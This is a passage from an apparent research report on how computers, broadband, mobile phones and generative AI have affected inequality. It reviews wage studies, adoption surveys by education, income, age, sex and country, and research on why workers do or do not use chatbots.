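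The pencil premium was also less durable than the computer premium. Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, repeated the analysis with the 1998–99 round of the same German survey. Pencil users still earned about 6% more before adjustment, but the difference was not significant after she adjusted for personal characteristics and job tasks. Computer users earned 12% to 13% more with the same adjustments, and about 8% more with controls for detailed occupation and other factors. She suggests that the two groups had come to do different work. In 1979 both were typically office workers, technicians and sales clerks, but by the late 1990s pencil users were more often mechanics, electricians or nurses. These results weaken the comparison with pencils, but the remaining 8% could still reflect ability that the survey did not measure.

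Critics also questioned the timing. The sociologist Michael Handel points out in *Computers and the Wage Structure* that most of the growth in American wage inequality after 1979 came in the early 1980s, too early for computers to be the main cause. Fewer than 10% of American workplaces had a personal computer in 1984, although a quarter of workers already used a computer of some kind, including terminals connected to large central machines. According to NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, Autor, Katz and Krueger estimated that computers may explain 30% to 50% of the extra growth in demand for skilled workers since 1970.

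Following the same workers over time removes some of these difficulties. In *Make Money Surfing the Web?*, DiMaggio and Bonikowski (2008) tracked Americans' earnings over 13-month periods at the end of the internet boom and found that internet users' pay grew faster than non-users'. Use at work had the strongest link with earnings, but people who went online only at home also did better than non-users. Employers giving the best equipment to favoured staff cannot explain the home users' gains. Home users may have heard about more jobs, or impressed employers by knowing a fashionable technology. But ambition could explain both their internet use and their pay rises, as it could in the British study of social class.

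### Norway's broadband roll-out

In Norway in the early 2000s, the year a place got broadband seems to have had little to do with its workers' prospects. Parliament had decided that broadband should reach every part of the country at a uniform price, but money was limited, and mountains and fjords made some places much harder to connect, so municipalities got broadband in different years.

Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015) linked the share of households that could get broadband in each municipality to data on workers and firms from 2001 to 2007. For example, one town might get broadband in 2002 and another in 2005. Graduates might always have earned more in the first town, but the researchers look at changes within each town, which removes that difference. A national boom would raise wages in both towns, so it cancels out too. If graduates' pay rises in the first town after 2002 and in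 the second only after 2005, broadband is the most likely cause.

The comparison would still mislead if planners had first connected the towns where graduates' pay was about to rise anyway. Akerman and colleagues found no link between the timing of the roll-out and a municipality's industries, skill mix or earlier growth in wages and employment. More urban municipalities got broadband sooner until 2002, but leaving out the largest cities made no important difference to the results, and neither did allowing each municipality its own wage trend.

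The table gives their estimates of what happened when broadband availability in a municipality went from none of its households to all of them.

| Education | Hourly wages | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|
| College or university degree | +2.0% | +2.3 points |
| High-school diploma only | −0.8%, not significant | +0.4 points, not significant |
| No high-school diploma | −1.1% | −0.4 points, not significant |

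Graduates gained in both pay and employment. The loss of pay was statistically significant only for people who had not finished high school, and they were no less likely to have a job, though the paper's summary describes the outcomes of unskilled workers as worse. The effects were modest. Graduates earned about 30% more an hour than otherwise similar people without a diploma before broadband, and about 35% more once it was fully available.

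The firms' accounts show the same pattern. Before the roll-out, spending 1% more on graduates' wages was associated with 0.13% more output. With full broadband availability, the figure rose to 0.20%. For workers without a diploma, it fell from 0.30% to 0.27%. This fits the definition of strong bias, in which one group becomes more productive and the other less.

Workers received only a small part of the benefit from broadband, at least at first. Akerman and colleagues calculate that graduates received about 20% of the increase in their productivity as higher pay, and firms kept the rest. The largest gap that broadband opened in these years may therefore have been between firms' owners and their workers, one that can't be seen by comparing wages.

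They also tested whether the tasks in a job could explain the results. For workers in the wage survey whose occupation they knew, they scored each job by how much abstract, routine and manual work it involved. When broadband availability rose by 10 percentage points, pay in a job at the 75th percentile for abstract work rose by 0.9% relative to pay in a job at the 25th percentile. For routine work, relative pay fell by 0.2%, and manual work made no difference. Allowing for education hardly changed the estimates, so people without a degree who spent the day solving problems also tended to gain, and graduates doing routine work gained less than other graduates.

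This supports the task account indirectly. The scores come from American descriptions of occupations, and Akerman and colleagues could not observe how firms reorganised their work after they got broadband. Early adopters also tended to employ more graduates and use more computers already. Later adopters may have used broadband differently, so the long-run effect could be larger or smaller.

### American counties

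Business use of advanced internet technology was associated with substantial wage growth in only 6% of US counties between 1995 and 2000, according to *The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2012). Those counties were already rich, populous and well educated, and had many firms that relied on information technology. Many people had expected the internet to help remote places most, because distance would matter less, but the paper found no sign of this.

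Forman and colleagues used "advanced" to mean applications such as online purchasing or technical support, which firms needed skilled staff to set up. They excluded email and web browsing, which had no clear link with wage growth. Their working paper compares 163 favoured counties with 2,580 others. Average wages grew by 28.6% in the favoured counties, and advanced internet use accounted for 6.5 percentage points of that. In the other counties wages grew by 20.5%, and advanced internet use accounted for 0.2 points.

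The two groups began to diverge in this way only in 1996, just after the commercial internet took off, which makes it less likely that an older advantage of these counties was responsible. But the data contain only average wages for each county, so the finding compares rich and poor places and is not evidence about rich and poor people within them. A cleaner in San Francisco may have shared in the growth, or all of it may have gone to the engineers whose offices she cleaned.

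### Fast internet, phones and mobile money in poorer countries

Studies in poorer countries have found several cases in which people with little money or schooling gained a good deal. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) used a method much like the Norwegian one. Undersea cables from Europe reached different African countries in different years, and only places near the land cable network could benefit at once. In data from 12 countries, employment in those places rose by between 3% and 13%, depending on the survey, relative to places further from the network.

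Most of the new jobs were in more skilled occupations, as the theory of skill bias predicts. But less educated people also became more likely to work, and places without a connection did not seem to lose out as a result. New firms opened, and existing ones became more productive and exported more. Fast internet can therefore favour skilled occupations and still leave people with little schooling better off. This is consistent with relative bias without strong bias.

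Robert Jensen's *The Digital Provide* (2007) is about mobile phones, a much simpler technology. Service reached three stretches of the coast of Kerala, in southern India, at different times between 1997 and 2001. Before that, fishermen at sea could not find out where buyers were. One morning in January 1997, 11 boats in the village of Badagara found no buyers and dumped their fish, while 27 buyers within 15 kilometres were about to go home without any. Once service arrived, fishermen within range could call several markets before deciding where to land. Prices along the coast became almost equal, waste disappeared, fishermen's profits rose by about 8% and consumers paid about 4% less. Fishermen without phones also gained, though less, because they no longer had to land their fish at an oversupplied beach.

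M-PESA, a service that started in Kenya in 2007, lets users pay cash to a local agent, send the value by phone and have the recipient collect it from another agent. *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) compared households in areas where the number of agents grew quickly with households in areas where it grew slowly. It estimated that M-PESA had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of poverty. The effects were larger for households headed by women, and many women moved from farming into small businesses.

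Their earlier research suggests how this worked. When a family without mobile money suffered a bad harvest or an illness, its spending fell by about 7%, but families with mobile money hardly had to cut back, because relatives could send help quickly. The poverty estimate is less certain than the roll-out estimates from Norway, because agents choose where to open. If they chose places that were about to prosper, some of the growth attributed to M-PESA would have happened anyway.

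### Why some technologies helped poorer people

Phones and mobile money are easier to use than the business software in the American counties, which is the most obvious difference between them. Even a fisherman who cannot read can make a call. But ease of use does not guarantee a benefit. *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers* (Fafchamps and Minten, 2012) reports an experiment in 100 villages in Maharashtra, where some farmers received crop prices and weather forecasts by text message. On average, they did not get significantly higher prices for their crops. Knowing a price helps only people who didn't already know it and can act on it, as a fisherman can by sailing to another beach.

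Technology doesn't always have to be simple for less educated workers to gain from it. The African firms that hired more people used the same kind of technology as the Norwegian ones. A driver or guard at a new export business benefits from its fast connection without going online. Employment didn't rise in the same way among less educated Norwegians, perhaps because Norwegian firms already had telephones, dial-up internet and good access to foreign customers, so broadband improved existing businesses more than it created new ones. Even in a rich country, the effect can depend on who gets the connection. Comcast's cheap broadband went to poor American families rather than to firms, and seems to have helped some parents into work.

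Who keeps the gain also matters. A Keralan boat crew sold its own catch, so a better price went directly to the crew and the boat's owner. In Norway, the firm owned the output and passed on only part of the extra value, even to graduates, whose skills were in demand. If Rosa used her phone to find private clients and set her own rates, she would be in much the same position as a fisherman who owned his boat. But the cleaning company could keep most of the saving if it used the same phone to assign her more offices in the same hours.

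We cannot tell from these cases which difference matters most, because several usually occur together. M-PESA was easy to use, replaced slow and risky ways of sending cash, and let families keep most of what they sent. It also needed tens of thousands of agents with cash on hand. Without one nearby, a phone would have been little help to a family whose harvest had failed.

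## Whether the same groups are ahead in using generative AI

Generative AI became a mass-market technology in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. People who expect it to repeat the internet's history of inequality rely on three premises:

- The same groups adopt it first, and by as wide a margin.
- Motivation and skill still decide who uses it well.
- The gains go mainly to people who were already ahead.

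Any one of these might not hold even if the others do. Cleaners might adopt chatbots as quickly as lawyers but benefit less from the answers, so inequality would grow even without a gap in adoption. Or lawyers might adopt chatbots first but gain little, because chatbots help most with things lawyers already do well.

Whether the same groups lead in using generative AI is a separate question from whether they lead by as much as before. Surveys show fairly clearly who leads. The size of the lead is harder to judge, because that requires a fair comparison with computers or the internet at a similar stage.

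### Current use by education, income, age and sex

Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) covers people aged 16 to 74 who had used generative AI in the previous three months. For the United States, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. It doesn't give figures by education, but the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, an American survey organisation, does.

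| Groups compared | Place and date | Share using AI | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, medium and low education | EU, 2025 | 49.0%, 25.7%, 22.3% | 27 points |
| Bachelor's degree, some college, high school or less | US, November 2025, personal use | 78%, 60%, 50% | 28 points |
| Upper, middle and lower income | US, February 2026, chatbots | 66%, 49%, 41% | 25 points |
| Aged 16–24 and 65–74 | EU, 2025 | 64%, 7% | 57 points |
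| Aged 18–29 and 65 or over | US, February 2026, chatbots | 66%, 23% | 43 points |
| Men and women | EU, 2025 | 35%, 30% | 5 points |
| Men and women | US, February 2026, chatbots | 50%, 47% | 3 points |

Young, educated and well-off people are ahead, as they were with the internet. In OECD countries in 2025, the gap in use was largest by age, at 53.6 percentage points, compared with about 21 each by education and income and 4.2 by sex (OECD, 2026). Unemployed people were nearly as likely to use generative AI as people with jobs (36.7% and 41.1%), but only 12.5% of retired people and others outside the labour force used it.

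Older people have largely caught up in using the internet but have fallen behind in using generative AI. *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026) summarises a later OECD report. Internet use among people aged 55 to 74 rose from 58% in 2015 to 87% in 2025, but only 14% of this age group used generative AI. Van Dijk described a similar setback when broadband replaced slower connections.

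The European figures understate the gap in AI use between education levels. They show people with low education almost as likely to use AI as those with medium education. But Eurostat classifies people by the education they have completed, so a 17-year-old still at school counts as having low education, and about three-quarters of students in OECD countries use generative AI. In Czechia, the rate is 47.2% for people with low education, compared with 35.4% nationally. Adults who left school at fifteen and never went back probably use AI much less than the average for their group suggests.

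People in the highest-income households are the main users of AI in 22 EU countries, but those in the lowest-income households lead in Belgium and Slovakia (Euronews, 2026). Students may also explain these exceptions, since a student living alone has a low income and is very likely to use AI.

In NORC's surveys of Americans, the education gap in personal use grew from 20 percentage points in April 2025 to 28 in November. Each survey had only 1,100 to 1,250 respondents, so sampling error could account for the change. The gap was larger at work, where 74% of people with a bachelor's degree used generative AI, compared with 38% of those with a high-school education or less.

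Men's lead is small by most measures and may be shrinking. Pew found a gap of 11 points in 2024 and 3 points in 2026, although it changed the question between surveys. The internet's gender gap closed in a similar way during the 1990s. But American men are still more likely than women to use chatbots daily (27% compared with 20%). *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* (Marken, 2026) reports that 27% of male college students and 17% of female students use AI daily for coursework. NORC found men 9 points ahead in personal use in November 2025, so it is too early to say that the gap has closed.

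Generative AI use departs most from the internet's history in its differences by race. In 1998, White American households were almost three times as likely as Black households to have the internet. In Pew's 2026 survey, 49% of Black adults, 49% of Hispanic adults and 46% of White adults used chatbots. Asian adults were well ahead, at 70%, and remained so after Pew allowed for age, sex, income and education.

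### Compared with computers at work in 1984

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, matched technologies by the number of years since the first mass-market product. For computers, they counted from the release of the IBM PC in August 1981. The Census Bureau asked Americans in October 1984 whether they used a computer for their job. Bick and his colleagues asked a national sample almost the same question about generative AI in August and November 2024, about two years after ChatGPT appeared.

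| Workers aged 18 to 64 | Used generative AI at work, 2024 | Used a computer at work, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| No bachelor's degree | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Bachelor's degree | 36.2% | 42.5% |
| Graduate degree | 41.1% | 42.3% |
| Aged 18–29 | 28.7% | 24.8% |
| Aged 50–64 | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Men | 29.1% | 21.6% |
| Women | 23.5% | 29.6% |

Workers with degrees were about twice as likely as other workers to use computers, and the same was true of generative AI. Men were more likely than women to use generative AI, but women were more likely to use computers, because many of the first office computers went to secretaries, most of whom were women.

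Comparing technologies after the same number of years mixes how fast they spread with how unequally they spread. The percentage-point gap between groups changes as a technology spreads, so a technology that spreads twice as fast as another will have a different gap after three years, even if it spreads no more or less equally.

This hardly affects the figures for work, because similar shares of workers used computers in 1984 (25%) and generative AI in 2024 (26.5%). The comparison happened to match the level of use as well as the time. It would have been misleading outside work, where 34% of people used generative AI, compared with 5% for computers.

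The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raised its estimate of the share of workers using generative AI at work each week in late 2024 from 23% to 27%, and concluded that AI had spread faster at work than the PC. Use has kept growing since. The same team's tracker, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), estimates that 61.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for any purpose in the second quarter of 2026. In a Gallup survey from the same quarter, described in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), 52% of workers used AI in their jobs and 15% used it daily.

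### Compared with the internet at equal use

In *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, Watanabe (2026) compared the gap in generative AI use between people with high and low education with the same gap in internet use, when the internet was about as widely used. For each European country, Watanabe took the share of people who used generative AI in 2025 and looked for the year when the share using the internet was closest, within 5 percentage points. In Spain, for example, 37.9% used generative AI in 2025 and 36.6% used the internet in 2003. All the figures come from the same Eurostat survey programme.

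In the 16 countries that could be matched, the median education gap was 28.6 points for generative AI and 56.4 for the internet. The AI gap was smaller in 15 of them, and the median difference between the two gaps was 27.6 points. The median ratio between the two groups' rates was also lower for AI, at about 2.8 compared with about 3.9 for the internet, but this result was less consistent, as four countries illustrate.

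| Country | AI in 2025, low and high education | Internet, low and high education | Gap in points, internet then AI | Ratio, internet then AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 20.2%, 50.6% | 14.9%, 71.2% (2003) | 56, then 30 | 4.8, then 2.5 |
| Romania | 10.0%, 41.0% | 1.7%, 65.8% (2006) | 64, then 31 | 39, then 4.1 |
| Malta | 14.9%, 71.5% | 28.4%, 91.6% (2007) | 63, then 57 | 3.2, then 4.8 |
| North Macedonia | 10.5%, 43.8% | 10.8%, 43.9% (2004) | 33, then 33 | 4.1, then 4.2 |

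Ratios are unstable when one of the rates is close to zero. If Romania's 1.7% had been 2.7%, the ratio for the internet would have been 24 instead of 39, but the percentage-point gap would have changed by only one point. In Malta the ratio and the point gap moved in opposite directions.

The ratio result also depends on which countries are included. Five countries were matched to their first internet year on record, so an earlier year might have matched better. Without those five, the ratio is smaller for AI in 9 of 11 countries. If each country were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6.5% of the time. When Watanabe required a match within 2.5 percentage points, the ratio was smaller for AI in 7 of 10 countries, which could easily happen by chance. The gap in percentage points was smaller for AI in all 11 countries under the first check and in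 9 of 10 under the second.

Students don't seem to explain why the gap in percentage points was smaller for AI. Their median rate of use was about 86% for both technologies. Among people aged 25 to 54, a group that leaves out most students, the AI gap was still smaller in all 12 countries that could be matched, by a median of 21.7 points.

### Why education levels affect the comparison

The education mix of the population is a more serious problem. Europe has a larger share of graduates now than in the mid-2000s, and graduates raise the overall rate of use, so a country can reach the same overall rate with lower rates in each education group. In this made-up example, graduates were 20% of the population when the internet was spreading and are 40% now.

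| | Graduates who use it | Others who use it | Overall, if 20% are graduates | Overall, if 40% are graduates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, 2025 | 49% | 24% | 29% | 34% | 25 points |
| Internet, later year | 70% | 25% | 34% | 43% | 45 points |
| Internet, earlier year | 55% | 20% | 27% | 34% | 35 points |

Overall AI use in 2025 is 34%, the same as overall internet use in the later internet year. The simple method therefore compares these two years, and by that comparison the AI gap is 20 points smaller than the internet gap. But with today's share of graduates, internet use in the later year would have been 43%. The earlier year is therefore a fairer match, and the AI gap is only 10 points smaller than the internet gap was then.

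Watanabe made this adjustment by recalculating past internet use with each country's 2025 education mix, which reduced the median difference from 27.6 points to 11.5. Another check gave a difference of 10.0 points. It matched the years by the rate of use among people with medium education, which does not depend on how many graduates there are.

Education does not explain all of that fall from 27.6 to 11.5 points, because only seven countries could be matched, one of which, Ireland, was not in the main comparison. For the other six, the original method gives a median difference of about 16 points, so much of the fall seems to come from losing countries with large differences. With so few countries, neither 10 points nor 11.5 is a precise estimate, but both checks still suggest a smaller gap for AI.

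The internet spread early in many of the missing countries. Eurostat's series starts in 2002, and by the first year with suitable data, internet use in Germany, France, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium and the Nordic countries of the EU was already well above the 2025 level of AI use. Spain is the only one of the EU's five most populous countries in the comparison, and the result may not hold for the missing countries. Watanabe had seen some of the figures beforehand and expected the AI gap to be smaller, though the paper reports the checks that went against this expectation as well as those that supported it.

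Pew's surveys allow a rough version of the same comparison for income in the United States, where the internet did spread early. In 2000, when 52% of American adults used the internet, the highest income group was 47 points ahead of the lowest. In 2026, when 49% used chatbots, upper-income adults were 25 points ahead of lower-income adults. The odds ratio is also much lower for chatbots, at 2.8 compared with 8.3 for the internet. Pew now defines the income groups differently, but that is unlikely to explain why the gap is only about half as large.

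### Why AI resembles office computers more than the early internet

Bick and colleagues found that the education gap in generative AI use was about as large as it had been for office computers, while Watanabe found it was smaller than it had been for the early internet. These findings are compatible because the two papers used different benchmarks. Method is not the main reason the results differ, since the American work figures also happened to compare the technologies at similar levels of overall use.

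Cost is a likely reason why poorer and less educated people are less far behind in using generative AI than they were in using the internet at home. An employer normally paid for an office computer, so a worker's own income mattered little, but a household that wanted the internet in the early 2000s needed a computer, a modem and a monthly contract. Bick and colleagues note that ChatGPT is available free or through a cheap subscription and takes no technical expertise to use. They use this to explain how fast AI has spread, but it could also explain the smaller gap. The remaining gap would then come from differences in jobs, interest and confidence.

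A newer technology is not necessarily used more equally, though. Watanabe also compared internet banking with the internet at equal levels of overall use. The ratio of use between education groups was larger for banking in 12 of 15 countries, and the gaps in percentage points were about the same for both.

The evidence that people with more education and higher incomes are ahead in using generative AI is stronger than the evidence that they are as far ahead as they were with the internet. The age gap remains very large, but nobody has yet made a like-for-like comparison with the internet's age gap across all age groups.

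### Differences between countries

Microsoft publishes the most regular international figures on generative AI use. It divides the world into a "Global North" of mostly rich countries and a "Global South" of mostly poorer ones. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026), the first-quarter 2026 figures from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), and the second-quarter figures from a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026).

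| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap has widened in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio between the two rates has hardly changed. The gap in home internet access between White and Black Americans followed a similar pattern in the late 1990s.

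The levels of use are much less certain than the trend. Microsoft records activity on its own platforms and adjusts for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that the estimates leave out people with under 90 minutes of recorded activity a month, use a regional average for some countries, and have limited coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The adjustments matter most where people go online mainly by phone, because Microsoft records little phone activity. For the United States, Microsoft's estimate in the second quarter of 2026 was 33.0%, just over half the 61.8% that Bick and colleagues found in a survey.

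Use of generative AI also varies greatly among rich countries. In Eurostat's survey, it ranged from 18% in Romania and 20% in Italy to 48% in Denmark and 56% in Norway. Workplace use differs within Europe and between Europe and the United States, and *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) attributes an important share of these differences to the kinds of workers and firms each country has. Use is also higher where firms encourage it.

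Language is another obstacle, because chatbots work best in languages with a lot of text online. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites an estimate that, in countries whose main languages are poorly represented, use is 20% lower than income, internet access and population would predict. It also cites research on ChatGPT that likewise found the highest rates of use in high-income countries, and work from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, that found considerable growth in low- and middle-income countries.

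### What early users in poorer countries did with it

Daepp and Slaughter studied what people used a chatbot for by analysing 686,722 anonymised conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Copilot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 people from each country or territory and used a language model to sort the conversations into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care and leisure.

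Schooling was the most common main purpose for using the chatbot in two-thirds of countries, and it was more common in poorer countries. Its correlation with national income per person was −0.64, compared with −0.38 for paid work and +0.69 for leisure. This pattern is the reverse of the usage gap by education among Dutch internet users. If schoolwork counts as capital-enhancing, the chatbot's users in poorer countries were using it in the more advantageous way.

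But the early users in low-income countries may not have been poor. They had a device, a connection and often good English, and could well have been university students from comfortable families. A comparison between countries can't show how use differs between richer and poorer people within one country. Poorer countries also have younger populations, so more of their users are likely to be at school. Daepp and Slaughter counted only people with at least five conversations, which leaves out anyone who tried the chatbot and gave up. The sorting of conversations by purpose was also imperfect, since two human reviewers agreed only about 70% of the time.

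### Phones, free versions and subscriptions

A chatbot requires less equipment than the main uses of the internet did in 2000. Rosa could use her phone to photograph the letter from the housing office and ask which document counts as proof of income. A few typed questions would use little of her prepaid data. Many people also come across generative AI without looking for it. In Pew's survey, 60% of American adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, more than the 49% who used chatbots.

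The older requirements still apply, however. ITU counts 2 billion people who are offline and so cannot use even a free chatbot. Digital Watch's *Global AI adoption rises quickly but benefits remain unequal* reports that nearly half the world lacks the basics for using AI. Using a free chatbot also requires paying for a phone and data, and in some countries a basic data plan costs 6% of average income.

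AI users also differ in whether they pay for a subscription. AI companies commonly offer paying customers stronger models or higher usage limits. At $20 a month, a subscription costs $240 a year, which is 0.4% of a $60,000 income and 24% of a $1,000 income. Surveys that measure only whether people use AI don't distinguish subscribers from free users, just as surveys of internet access once didn't distinguish broadband from dial-up. If the best models improve faster than the free ones, access to good models could become more unequal even as the gap in adoption shrinks.

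Some employers pay for their workers' AI subscriptions. According to the OECD, 52.0% of large firms used AI in 2025, compared with 17.4% of small ones. An analyst at a bank may have a paid assistant connected to her files, while a cleaner at a small company may have only a free chatbot on her phone. This could be one reason the education gap in Americans' AI use is wider at work than at home, although graduates are also more likely to have jobs in which a chatbot is useful. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask people which version they use and who pays for it.

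## Motivation and skill in using generative AI

A cleaner with a free chatbot and an analyst with a paid one may also differ in how much they want to use AI and how well they can use it. Motivation and skill both affected who gained from the internet. The second premise is that they also determine who uses generative AI well, even though a chatbot requires little more than typing a question.

### Whether chat removes the skill barrier

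Much of the difficulty people had with the internet was in operating it. A chatbot replaces most of the menus, windows and links with a box to type into. Rosa could ask about her housing form in her own words, spelling mistakes included, instead of choosing between fifty search results. If she didn't understand the answer, she could ask for a simpler one.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*, used records of Americans' browsing to estimate how much people gained from ChatGPT. They estimated that people without any college education got more from each use, relative to a search engine, than similar people who had been to college. They suggest that chat may be an "equalizer", because its answers are easy to read and people with less education get less out of a search engine.

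The opposing argument is that people still need skill to use a chatbot, but now they need it to ask good questions and judge the answers. A chatbot won't take into account that two agencies pay Rosa unless she mentions it, and she may not realise that it matters. Chatbots can also produce fluent text that is false, and Ma and colleagues note that the evidence for an answer may be missing or hard to check.

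Agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, also require people to delegate. If Rosa asked an agent to complete the form, she would have to decide which of her accounts it could use and check the form before the agent sent it. She could spot a wrong figure only if she understood the question on the form. A chatbot's mistake does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent may send the form before anyone notices the mistake.

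Better models will probably make it easier to ask questions, for example by prompting Rosa to say how she is paid. They may not help people judge the answers, because someone whose chatbot is right 99 times out of 100 gets little practice at noticing mistakes.

If this is right, chat removes most of the need for medium-related skills but leaves much of the need for content-related skills, which varied most with education in the Dutch tests. The age gap should shrink, because older people in those tests had trouble mainly with operating the technology, but it is still the widest gap in AI use. Older people may see less use for chatbots, or may not know how easy they are because they haven't tried one.

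### Awareness of AI

People are unlikely to seek out a technology they don't know about. *Rich more likely to use AI study finds* (Taylor & Francis) summarises research by Wang, Zhou and Liu (2026) on 10,087 American adults. Those with more education or income were more likely to recognise where everyday products use AI. Feeling well informed about AI predicted this awareness better than using AI did. Wang attributes this to many people using AI without noticing, for instance when a streaming service recommends a film. She argues that differences in awareness can matter, because job applicants who know that employers screen applications with AI can write theirs accordingly.

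These data are from 2022, and ChatGPT came out only on 30 November that year, so they are of little use for judging awareness of chatbots. In *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, a paper from the Phoenix Center, an American think tank, Ford and Ford (2026) also criticise the method. The question about AI use offered answers from "less often" to "almost constantly" but no "never", and the analysis treated the steps between answers as equal. Ford and Ford call the findings questionable but accept that the direction may be right. The missing "never" is the more serious fault, because without it light users can't be separated from non-users. It affects the result on awareness less. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (2023) also linked awareness to education and income.

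### The belief trap

Someone who has heard of chatbots may still think they are useless. Ma and colleagues call this a "belief trap" when the opinion keeps the person from learning that it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives Rosa two bad answers about her form. She decides that it is no good and goes back to searching the web, so she never finds out that it could have helped her with other things.

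Ma and colleagues studied a company's records of the websites that 11,752 Americans visited in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Only 1,386 opened ChatGPT, and they analyzed the 1,344 who used it at least twice.

In the model, everyone starts with the same uncertain belief about how useful ChatGPT is. Each use gives a person a noisy signal of how useful it is to them, and they average these signals with their starting belief. After n uses, the weight on experience is n/(n + σ²/σ₀²), where σ² is the noise in a single use and σ₀² is the uncertainty of the starting belief. People with noisier signals therefore learn more slowly. The updated belief determines how likely they are to choose ChatGPT over a search engine next time and so get another signal. People can also learn from news articles about ChatGPT.

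Ma and colleagues compared two imaginary users. The slow learner is a non-white woman aged 35 to 47 who has no college education, never searches in English and has a job that chatbots can't help with. The fast learner is a white, college-educated man under 35 who searches only in English and has a job well suited to chatbots. The published estimates imply that she needs about 17 uses to learn as much as he learns from one. The table shows how much each characteristic contributes. The last column comes from a version of the model that uses age in years instead of three age groups.

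| Slow learner compared with fast learner | Uses she needs to match one of his | With age in years |
|---|---|---|
| No college, college | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Aged 35–47, under 35 | 1.2 | not comparable |
| Woman, man | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Non-white, white | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| No searches in English, all in English | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Job least suited to chatbots, job most suited | 2.1 | 1.8 |

There is weak evidence that less educated people are slower to learn what chatbots can do. Education makes only a small difference in the main model and almost none in the other version, where people who searched less in English learned faster rather than slower. The differences by race and type of job are more consistent.

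Ma and colleagues then simulated each user 10,000 times. They counted a user as trapped if, after a year, her chance of choosing ChatGPT was less than 1% of what it would have been had she known its true value. The slow learner was much more likely to be trapped, even when ChatGPT was equally useful to both. If she began with 200 to 400 training uses, equivalent to less than 25 days of looking things up at the average rate, her risk fell to about the same as his. Reading news about ChatGPT at the sample's average rate would have taken two to four years to have the same effect.

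The benefit of training follows largely from the model's assumptions. In the model, people's experiences reflect ChatGPT's usefulness accurately on average, so anyone who keeps using it ends up with roughly the right opinion of it. In a real course, people might keep asking poor questions and getting poor answers. The data also exclude everyone who never tried ChatGPT, so the simulation is about people who give up early. Ma and colleagues inferred how useful ChatGPT was from how often people chose it, which doesn't show that users got better answers.

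### What held Danish workers back

In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) tested more directly whether people avoid ChatGPT because they underrate it. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they surveyed about 18,000 Danes in eleven occupations where it could save time, including teachers, office clerks, accountants and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of their pay and careers.

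Humlum and Vestergaard found that almost all the workers they studied had heard of ChatGPT, and 41% had used it for work. Within each occupation, users tended to be younger and less experienced, and had earned slightly more before ChatGPT existed. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it, and the gap was still 12 points between women and men in the same workplace with similar tasks and other characteristics.

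People who had never used ChatGPT thought it could halve the time needed for 30.6% of their tasks, only slightly less than the 32.6% that users estimated. Yet only 3.3% of them intended to use it for those tasks in the next two weeks, compared with 36.3% of users.

Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers why they did not plan to use a tool they believed would save so much time. The most common reasons were that they needed training (42%) and that their employer restricted its use (36%). Fewer than 9% feared losing their jobs or becoming dependent on the technology. Some of those who asked for training may simply have been reluctant to try ChatGPT, but 13% of those who had already used it also said they needed training.

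The survey included an experiment in which some workers, chosen at random, saw experts' estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save in their tasks. This changed their beliefs, and the change lasted at least two weeks, but they used ChatGPT no more than the others did. This result doesn't refute the belief trap, since Ma and colleagues also found that people learn much less from reading than from using the tool. Two weeks is also a short time, and workers whose employers ban ChatGPT can't act on what they learn about time savings.

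Employers have since become much more favourable to AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a second survey of the same occupations, from late 2024, in which only about 6% of employers prohibited chatbots and 43% encouraged them. Among workers whose employer had done nothing, 41% had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. The share who had used one was 76% where employers only encouraged it. Where employers also provided training and a company chatbot, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), adds that employers' efforts narrowed the gaps in use between demographic groups.

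Some employers may have encouraged chatbot use because their staff were already keen, so these differences probably overstate the effect of encouragement. Still, the figures suggest that motivation at work depends partly on the employer. All eleven occupations involve desk or classroom work, whereas a cleaning company has less reason to give its cleaners a chatbot or an hour's training in using one.

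### People who choose not to use AI

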